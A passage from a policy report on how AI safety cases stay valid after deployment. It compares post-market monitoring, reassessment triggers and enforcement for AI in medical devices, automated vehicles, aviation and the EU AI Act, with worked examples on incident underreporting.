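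The rules are looser once a model is in use. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* states that risk assessment "may take place throughout a model's lifecycle", which allows later assessments but doesn't set when they must happen. It does require OpenAI to record why it considers a model's risks acceptable and which foreseeable conditions may undermine that reasoning. This is close to what a live safety case needs, provided that somebody regularly checks for those conditions. OpenAI also treats a single capability test as a lower bound, because better tools or prompts may later get more out of the same model. Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises* adds that updates are necessary if a model's capabilities change materially or new integrations raise the risk, and that OpenAI formally reviews the framework at least once a year.

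### Why the supplier's assessment is not enough

Frontier developers' safety frameworks mainly address much larger harms than an ordinary application is likely to cause. The Preparedness Framework defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. The Frontier Governance Framework has a lower threshold, but its examples are still a single incident with more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses. An accident in which a car with two passengers drives into floodwater would fall far below either threshold, although the street-closing agent's safety requirement exists solely to prevent such accidents.

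Other companies' frameworks have a similar focus. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), which assessed the frameworks of twelve companies against 65 criteria, describes them as plans for managing catastrophic risks. Developers also test for less severe problems, such as the omitted obstacles in OpenAI's comparison. Those results can help an operator choose a model and decide what to test, but they do not measure how often the agent will miss a flooded street when it runs with the operator's prompt, documents, tools and memory.

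The supplier also cannot see what the operator relies on to catch the model's mistakes. Suppose the agent misses 1% of necessary closures and a second agent catches 90% of those misses, so the pair just meets the limit of one in 1,000. If both agents use the same supplier's model, an update that makes it worse at reading tables could affect both. If the first agent then missed 3% and the second caught only half of those misses, 15 necessary closures in 1,000 would be missed. The update might still have improved the model's average score on the supplier's tests.

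## What do regulators require after approval?

An operator can choose to keep its safety case current, but the law sets the minimum it must do. Regulators differ in what they approve, what a maker must monitor, which events require a new assessment, and who can take a product out of use.

| Sector | What is approved | What must be monitored | What forces a new assessment | Who can stop use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
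| Medical devices, US | A device for a stated use | Deaths, serious injuries and malfunctions | A significant change outside an authorised change control plan | FDA |
| Medical devices, EU | A device and its maker's quality system, for up to five years | Incidents, plus field data that the maker must seek out | A significant change, or expiry of the certificate | National authorities |
| Automated vehicles, UN regulation | The driving system and its maker's safety management | Safety-related events on the road | A change that affects the approved system | The approving authority |
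| Automated vehicles, US | Nothing at federal level before sale, though some states issue permits | Crashes | No general federal rule | NHTSA through recalls, states through permits |
| Aircraft, EU and US | The type design | Failures and defects | A major design change | The aviation authority |
| High-risk AI, EU AI Act | The AI system, often by its own maker | Performance and compliance throughout its life | A "substantial modification" | National authorities |

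Nearly all the triggers for a new assessment are changes to the product. But more night driving in winter can push the pedestrian detector past its limit without any change that would require new approval. A regulator would learn of the problem only through the maker's monitoring, so the monitoring duties matter most for this kind of failure.

### Medical devices today

In the United States, a manufacturer generally has 30 days to tell the FDA about a death, a serious injury or a malfunction that could cause either. Hospitals must also report deaths and serious injuries, but reporting is voluntary for individual doctors. These rules work better for a pump that delivers ten times the intended dose than for a poorly calibrated sepsis model, because a patient the model fails to flag looks like any other patient who became ill. The FDA can order a surveillance study for some devices, but there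 is no general duty to recalculate a model's accuracy every quarter.

Thirty years after the first AI devices reached the American market, the FDA was still looking for better ways to assess them in use. On 30 September 2025 it asked for practical experience of measuring their real-world performance, including which data to rely on and what should trigger a reassessment, according to Crowell & Moring's *FDA Seeks Input on Real-World Performance of AI-Enabled Medical Devices*.

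Great Britain tightened its rules for all medical devices on 16 June 2025. Manufacturers must now run a surveillance system for each device and report serious incidents within 15 days, or sooner after a death. These duties apply to AI devices, but they were not designed for models whose performance can decline without an obvious incident.

### The British reforms

The Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA), which regulates medical devices in the UK, set up an independent commission on AI in September 2025. The commission gathered evidence from more than 12,000 people, according to MHRA's *Independent Commission led by NHS doctors sets out blueprint* (2026). MHRA published the commission's 44 recommendations on 10 September 2026 in *National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare* (2026).

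The commission would change all four points of comparison. A new kind of model would first get a staged authorisation, which the commission compares to a learner driver's L-plates. Selected hospitals would use the model under close supervision, and the maker would have to show that it works safely there before getting fuller authorisation. Monitoring would then continue for the device's working life. HTN's *National Commission into the Regulation of AI recommendations for shared responsibility* adds that makers would report performance more regularly and have a set process for disclosing that a model has got worse.

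The commission recommends predetermined change control plans for updates, similar to the American ones but with provisions for devices that keep adapting in use. It also wants stronger enforcement, including fines, and a public tool for looking up incidents by device.

HTN reports that makers of many AI products declare them Class I, the lowest risk class, and register them without independent assessment. The commission recommends more oversight of some of these products before use. That should come early in the reforms, because monitoring is hard to interpret without a reliable initial measurement. If nobody measured a tool's error rate at release, a hospital that finds a rate of 8% two years later cannot tell whether the tool has deteriorated.

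The UK government accepted all 44 recommendations on 6 October 2026, in MHRA's *Government Response to the National Commission's Recommendations on the Regulation of AI* (2026). *UK Regulation Of AI In Healthcare Will Move To Lifecycle Monitoring* (2026), a summary by the law firm Burges Salmon, lists the ten priorities for the first year. Four concern device regulation: a modernised framework, fair access and outcomes for patients, stronger assurance after devices reach the market, and safe updating with earlier access. Three concern the health service: conditions for safe deployment, readiness and training, and accountability. The other three are public transparency, clearer rules, and a more capable regulator with better evidence.

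| Date | Planned step |
|---|---|
| By December 2026 | Draft guidance on change control plans, including for adaptive devices |
| By spring 2027 | Consultation on which software counts as a medical device and how to classify its risk |
| By spring 2027 | Full implementation plan, with responsibilities and deadlines |
| During 2027 | Most of the further guidance, on subjects such as general-purpose models inside devices |
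| Every quarter | Meeting of a board drawn from regulators, health bodies and the UK's four nations |
| Every year after the plan | Progress report |

A preliminary version of the implementation plan is due by the end of 2026, according to *Reino Unido vai monitorar dispositivos médicos baseados em IA* (2026).

None of this has changed the law yet. Gowling WLG's *AI In Healthcare* (2026) explains that new definitions and risk classes will need secondary legislation after the consultation. On enforcement, the government has only accepted a recommendation that the MHRA explore additional powers. A separate Health Bill would allow ministers to create a licensing system in which the MHRA assesses devices itself, instead of relying on private "approved bodies" as it does now. Arnold & Porter's *Virtual And Digital Health Digest* (2026) notes that the bill leaves the details to later regulations.

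The MHRA is testing methods in AI Airlock, a programme in which makers, regulators and the National Health Service (NHS) try out real devices under supervision. Applications for its third phase opened on 6 October 2026. This phase focuses on surveillance after release and safe management throughout a device's life, according to the Health Research Authority's *Government response to AI in healthcare recommendations published* (2026). The government has given the programme £1.2 million a year from 2026 to 2029, the MHRA reports. That can pay for careful trials of monitoring, but not for monitoring across the NHS.

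The second phase ran from April 2025 to May 2026 and produced seven case studies, described in MHRA's *AI Airlock Sandbox Phase 2 Programme Report*. BioSpace's *The Regulation Of New Medical Tech Is Becoming A Lifelong Process* quotes two of the report's conclusions: controlled testing alone does not adequately represent performance in real use, and nobody can judge the regulatory significance of a change from its type alone. For example, the same update might be harmless in a tool that sorts images for a radiologist but dangerous in one that reports on them without a radiologist. The programme also found that people check a system less as it proves reliable, although seven case studies cannot show how large that effect is. Makers therefore have to monitor human oversight as well as the model.

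### The American question about uncertainty

On 18 August 2026 the FDA published *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, a discussion paper that covers risk, evaluation before approval and monitoring afterwards. Generative AI produces text or other content instead of choosing from fixed answers. Lenz (2026), in *Regulating a Moving Target*, counts 26 questions in the FDA paper, some about agents, and stresses that the paper is neither draft nor final guidance.

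Crowell & Moring's *FDA Seeks Input for Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* (2026) reports that the FDA is considering whether to accept more uncertainty about a device's benefits and risks before approval and rely more on monitoring afterward. The law firm Covington (2026) reads this as a sign that the FDA may be open to delaying some assurance work until after approval.

A tool that answers any medical question in free text can receive more kinds of input than any trial could cover, and it may give different answers to the same question. Longer testing before release would reduce the resulting uncertainty but leave much of it.

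However, the devices that would benefit most from monitoring may be the hardest to monitor. Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) describes a proposed scale of independence, from giving information to acting with full autonomy. When a tool only suggests a diagnosis, the doctor's own diagnosis is a check on it. A tool that prescribes by itself removes that check, just as the chest X-ray tool in the earlier example removed the second reading. A sensible rule would therefore accept more initial uncertainty only for less independent tools, or require doctors to keep reviewing a random sample of cases.

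Comments closed on 19 October 2026. Innolitics points out that the paper proposes no policy change and does not address whether its ideas fit within the FDA's existing legal powers. If they don't, Congress would have to act before the agency could make the exchange.

The discussion paper also asks about "master files" for foundation models, the general-purpose models that other products run on. In a master file, a supplier gives the regulator confidential information that a device maker can cite without seeing it. Britain is exploring a similar voluntary scheme, according to Burges Salmon. Master files would help device makers, but each file describes the model as it was when the file was written. Unless the supplier must update the file and warn device makers before each change, they could keep citing a description of a model that the supplier has already replaced.

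### Europe's five-year certificates

Under current EU law, a medical device certificate lasts at most five years. A notified body, a private organisation that a government has authorised to assess products, issues the certificate and audits the maker at least once a year. Makers of higher-risk devices must also update a safety report every year.

In December 2025 the European Commission proposed removing the five-year limit on certificates. Notified bodies would instead review each certificate at intervals that depend on the device's risk. The proposal would also make some audits and safety reports less frequent, mainly to reduce costs and delays.

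Ending the five-year limit would be a small loss for AI devices, because five years is too long to wait. Some of the clinical models that Kopanitsa followed lost calibration within months, so a review of field data after six months would protect patients better than a full renewal after five years.

Less frequent audits are more worrying. If only an auditor would find a problem, halving the number of audits doubles the average delay in finding it. A maker with good monitoring would notice most problems before an auditor did. Makers with poor monitoring most need an auditor, so a regulator should require evidence that a maker's monitoring works before reducing its audits.

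### Road vehicles

The UN regulation on automated driving systems comes close to making a live safety case a legal requirement. The UN's working party on automated vehicles approved the text in January 2026. The countries that use UN vehicle approvals include EU members, Britain and Japan, but not the United States.

An approval authority first audits how the maker manages safety, because a maker with poor procedures is unlikely to keep a good design safe. The authority then examines the maker's safety case and checks parts of it with tests on tracks and public roads. Once the vehicles are in service, the maker must monitor them and report safety-related events to the authority, which can compare those events with the claims it accepted.

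An older rule, UN Regulation 156, covers software updates. The maker must work out whether an update affects anything in the vehicle's approval and, if so, go back to the authority before releasing it. In the example fleet, a retrained pedestrian detector would clearly be such an update. An increase in night driving would not trigger the rule because the software would be the same, so the authority would have to rely on the in-service reports. If those reports covered only collisions and near misses, the emergency brake could keep the rise in missed detections from showing up in them for some time.

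Under American federal law, by contrast, makers certify for themselves that a vehicle meets federal standards, and those standards cover little of how driving software should behave. NHTSA has required reports of crashes involving automated vehicles since 2021. Since June 2025, companies have had five days to report the more serious ones, such as those in which a pedestrian is hit or an airbag deploys. The agency can investigate and force a recall, so the federal government mostly regulates these cars after they are on the road.

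States can act faster through permits. On 2 October 2023, a human-driven car hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a driverless car from Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary. The Cruise car hit her, stopped, then dragged her about 20 feet as it tried to pull over. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits 22 days later. The state later used the same kind of power to keep Waymo's driverless cars off its freeways.

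The case also showed a weakness of relying on companies to report on themselves. Cruise's first reports to NHTSA left out the dragging. In 2024 the company admitted to filing a false report and agreed to pay a criminal fine of $500,000, which was small for a company spending well over $1 billion a year. This omission was easy to discover because there had been an emergency call and a badly injured witness. If the company left out three months of missed detections in which the emergency brake had prevented a collision, nobody outside it would notice.

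Under Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, a self-driving vehicle must be as safe as a careful and competent human driver to be authorised, and a named company remains responsible for it afterwards. Ministers can suspend or withdraw an authorisation, and withholding safety information is a criminal offence. The government plans to bring the whole system into force in the second half of 2027, so there is no record yet of how it works in practice.

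### Aircraft

Aviation authorities review a design in detail before approving it, and then control every change to it. A major change needs a new approval, and the maker must report failures and defects. An authority can also ground a whole fleet with an airworthiness directive, an order that operators must follow before they fly again.

A component that kept learning in flight would not fit this system, because the design would change on every trip. In 2024, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) published machine learning guidance that covers only models that developers train beforehand and then freeze. The agency issued its first formal proposal for AI rules in November 2025, with comments open until February 2026. In its 2024 roadmap, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) distinguishes "learned" AI, which stays fixed in use, from "learning" AI, which changes in use. The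 FAA treats each new version of a learned component as needing to be assured again.

Neither agency has an outright legal ban on learning in operation, but neither has an accepted method for approving it, so it is barred in practice. This removes one source of change with little loss, because an airline can still collect data in flight and the maker can use the data to train the next version on the ground.

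A frozen model can still become unsafe when its surroundings change. Repainted runway markings, for instance, could mislead a model like the one in Denney and Pai's taxiing example. Aviation has an advantage in catching such problems because crews and airlines report many events in which nobody was hurt. NASA has run a confidential reporting system for American aviation since 1976, and people who report an unintentional mistake to it generally avoid a penalty. Hospitals and car companies have nothing as well established for AI.

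### The EU AI Act

The AI Act's lifetime duties apply to systems that the Act classes as high-risk, including AI that screens job applicants and AI that acts as a safety component in products such as medical devices and lifts. Cars and aircraft are on a separate list. The EU must take the high-risk requirements into account when it writes vehicle and aviation rules, but most of the Act does not apply directly to products on this list. The duties below therefore do not apply to the pedestrian detector. The December 2025 proposal on medical devices would move those devices to the separate list as well.

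For the systems it does cover, the Act requires continuous risk management throughout the system's life. The maker must have a monitoring plan, collect data on how the system performs in use, and use the results to reassess its risks. An organisation that uses the system must also monitor it, and must suspend use and tell the maker if it has reason to think the system presents a risk. Makers must report serious incidents within 15 days in most cases, within 10 days if someone dies, and within two days if the incident is widespread or disrupts critical infrastructure.

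A "substantial modification" requires a new assessment. This is a change after release that the maker did not plan for in the original assessment and that either affects compliance with the Act or alters the system's intended purpose. For a system that keeps learning, changes that the maker specified in the original assessment do not count as substantial modifications. This resembles the American change control plan, but the FDA has to authorise a plan, while many makers of high-risk systems in Europe carry out the original assessment themselves. Such a maker could define the permitted changes, approve its own definition and then judge whether each update stays within it.

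A substantial modification is defined as a change in the system, so a model that performs worse because a hospital has started entering its data later does not qualify. The maker must still correct a system that no longer meets the requirements. Whether the maker does so depends on its monitoring plan, which the Act requires to be proportionate to the risks but for which it sets no numerical requirements.

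In May 2026, negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states agreed to postpone the Act's start dates for these duties from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for most high-risk systems, and from August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for AI inside regulated products. The classification of some products is uncertain. Arnold & Porter report that MedTech Europe, an industry association, fears legal uncertainty for medical devices that combine AI with hand-written rules.

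Systems already on the market when the lifetime duties begin are exempt unless their design later changes significantly. This exemption does not cover systems intended for public authorities, but a private company could keep using an old model for years without the duties ever applying. The exemption gives the model's maker a reason to avoid major improvements. It also covers some of the unchanged models that are most likely to be used in conditions that no longer match their original tests.

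### Whether incident reporting works

All these systems depend on somebody noticing a problem and reporting it. The best evidence on how often that happens comes from medicines. A 2006 review of 37 studies by Lorna Hazell and Saad Shakir found that the typical reporting system missed 94% of suspected side effects. Reporting was better for serious reactions but still poor. The figure may not apply to AI devices, but there is reason to expect reporting to be worse for them. A doctor can suspect a new drug when a patient develops a rash, but may never learn that an AI tool cleared the first scan of a patient whose cancer was found late.

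Similarly, in Britain, many clinicians did not know that the Yellow Card scheme, which accepts reports about medicines and devices, covers AI devices, according to Mondaq's *AI In Healthcare*. This finding came from the national commission's call for evidence, which received 761 responses. The responses arrived between December 2025 and February 2026, according to HTN's *National commission into AI regulation highlights shared accountability, post-market surveillance, innovation* (2026), which also reports that 65% of respondents wanted more done on surveillance after release and 73% doubted that the current rules ensure safety and performance. Respondents chose to take part and may be unusually dissatisfied, so these percentages are better evidence of what worries people than of how often devices fail.

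Some AI products fall outside device reporting because the MHRA does not regulate software that only transcribes consultations or drafts letters for a clinician to check. An invented drug allergy in such a letter could hurt a patient as badly as a wrong diagnosis from a regulated device. Mills & Reeve's *AI In Healthcare* (2026) notes that England's health safety investigators have begun to examine these tools in hospitals, partly because the arrangements for reporting incidents are poorly understood.

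Missing reports make it hard to detect that a product is getting worse. Suppose a device normally causes 50 harmful incidents a year across a country, and staff report 6% of them. The regulator will receive about three reports a year. If it investigates whenever it receives seven or more in a year, it will have a false alarm in about 3% of years. If the device gets worse and causes 100 incidents a year, the regulator will receive about six reports and have only a 39% chance of investigating within the year. With complete reporting, a similar rule would almost certainly catch the change.

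The number of reports can also rise without the device becoming more dangerous. If a campaign reminded doctors about the Yellow Card scheme and doubled the reporting rate to 12%, the regulator would receive six reports a year instead of three. To interpret the count, the regulator needs to know how many patients the device was used on and roughly what share of incidents staff report, but at present it usually knows neither.

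Local evaluations could fill some of the gap, but MHRA's *How to seize the growing opportunities of AI and technology ahead* (2026) warns that many NHS evaluations are weak and that there are often strong incentives to overclaim the results. A hospital that has just bought a tool, and a manager who championed it, would both prefer a favourable result.

Collecting outcomes for every patient, or for a random sample, is better than waiting for someone to suspect a fault. A registry can do this for hospitals, much as the example vehicle logs each miss that its emergency brake catches.

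### Testing on the public

The factual case for lifetime oversight is strong. No trial before release could have included next winter's streets or a hospital's future laboratory equipment, and the Airlock programme reached the same conclusion about the limits of controlled testing based on real devices. Haris Shuaib, whose company Newton's Tree monitors AI for the NHS, says in the MHRA's announcement that performance can change once a system is in routine use. He has a commercial interest in this claim, but the clinical data on calibration support it.

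Critics fear that regulators will use monitoring to justify requiring less evidence before approval, which would turn patients and pedestrians into test subjects. Patients can at least be told that AI is involved in their care, as the British commission recommends, but pedestrians cannot opt out of encountering driverless cars.

How serious this is depends on how many people are exposed before the evidence arrives. Suppose a new diagnostic tool seriously harms one patient in 1,000. If hospitals first use it on 3,000 patients, it will harm about three, and there is a 95% chance of at least one case that could reveal the problem. If a million patients a year get the tool at once, it will harm about 1,000 in the first year. Staged authorisation can therefore prevent most of the harm if somebody follows up all 3,000 patients. If the regulator relied on voluntary reports and received 6% of them,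 there would be an 83% chance that it heard of no harm, and it would probably approve the tool for general use.

The answer to the American question about uncertainty therefore depends on how widely the tool is used and how closely patients are followed. Accepting more uncertainty is reasonable for a limited number of closely followed patients when the tool promises a real benefit, but not for everyone with ordinary incident reporting as the safeguard. Even if none of 3,000 patients were seriously harmed, the true rate of serious harm could probably be as high as one in 1,000, and that may be too high for a tool that millions will use.

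Experience with medicines gives another reason for caution. The FDA can approve some drugs early on limited evidence if the maker promises a later trial to confirm the benefit. In 2022 the inspector general of the US health department found that 104 of 278 such approvals still had incomplete trials, and about a third of those had at least one trial running late. Once a product is on sale, its maker has less reason to finish the trial quickly. The same could happen with an AI device approved on weaker evidence, unless its authorisation lapses when the maker does not deliver the promised data.

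The other objection is that lifetime monitoring will increase the burden on both providers and users of AI, as Mondaq's *Regulating AI In Healthcare* observes. If a hospital checks 100 cases a month for each of 50 tools and each check takes a clinician five minutes, the checks will take about 417 hours a month, or between two and three full-time staff. A small hospital would need almost as many hours as a large one, because the number of cases needed to detect a given rise in errors doesn't depend on the size of the hospital. Small makers have a similar disadvantage, since they must collect the same evidence from fewer customers.

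Jennifer Dixon, chief executive of the Health Foundation, the charity that did research for the commission, calls the NHS's capacity, skills and systems for monitoring "the real test". Part of the commission's answer is to have contracts state which risk controls the maker and the hospital will each provide, so that frontline staff don't carry the whole responsibility after deployment. The commission also warns of "liability sinks", in which the clinician is blamed for an error that the software and the organisation contributed to. In every group, between 77% and 88% of respondents told the commission that the current law on liability was inadequate or had significant gaps, but the commission left the solution to other work.

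Shared registries would make monitoring affordable for small hospitals, which contracts alone won't do. If 20 hospitals use the same model and each checks 100 cases a month, together they have 2,000 cases, enough to detect much smaller changes in the model than one hospital could alone. They would still have to look at each hospital's results separately.

Industry opposes the reforms less than the dispute might suggest. techUK's *Safe, Fast and Trusted* reports that two-thirds of industry respondents said the current British framework restricts innovation, and the trade association welcomed staged authorisation and lighter rules for low-risk tools. Under the reforms, makers would gain earlier sales and simpler updates, but the public would gain only if the monitoring happens and the regulator can stop a product that fails it. In Britain, earlier access and the new enforcement powers are both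 still plans, and introducing earlier access without those powers would benefit makers before it benefited patients.
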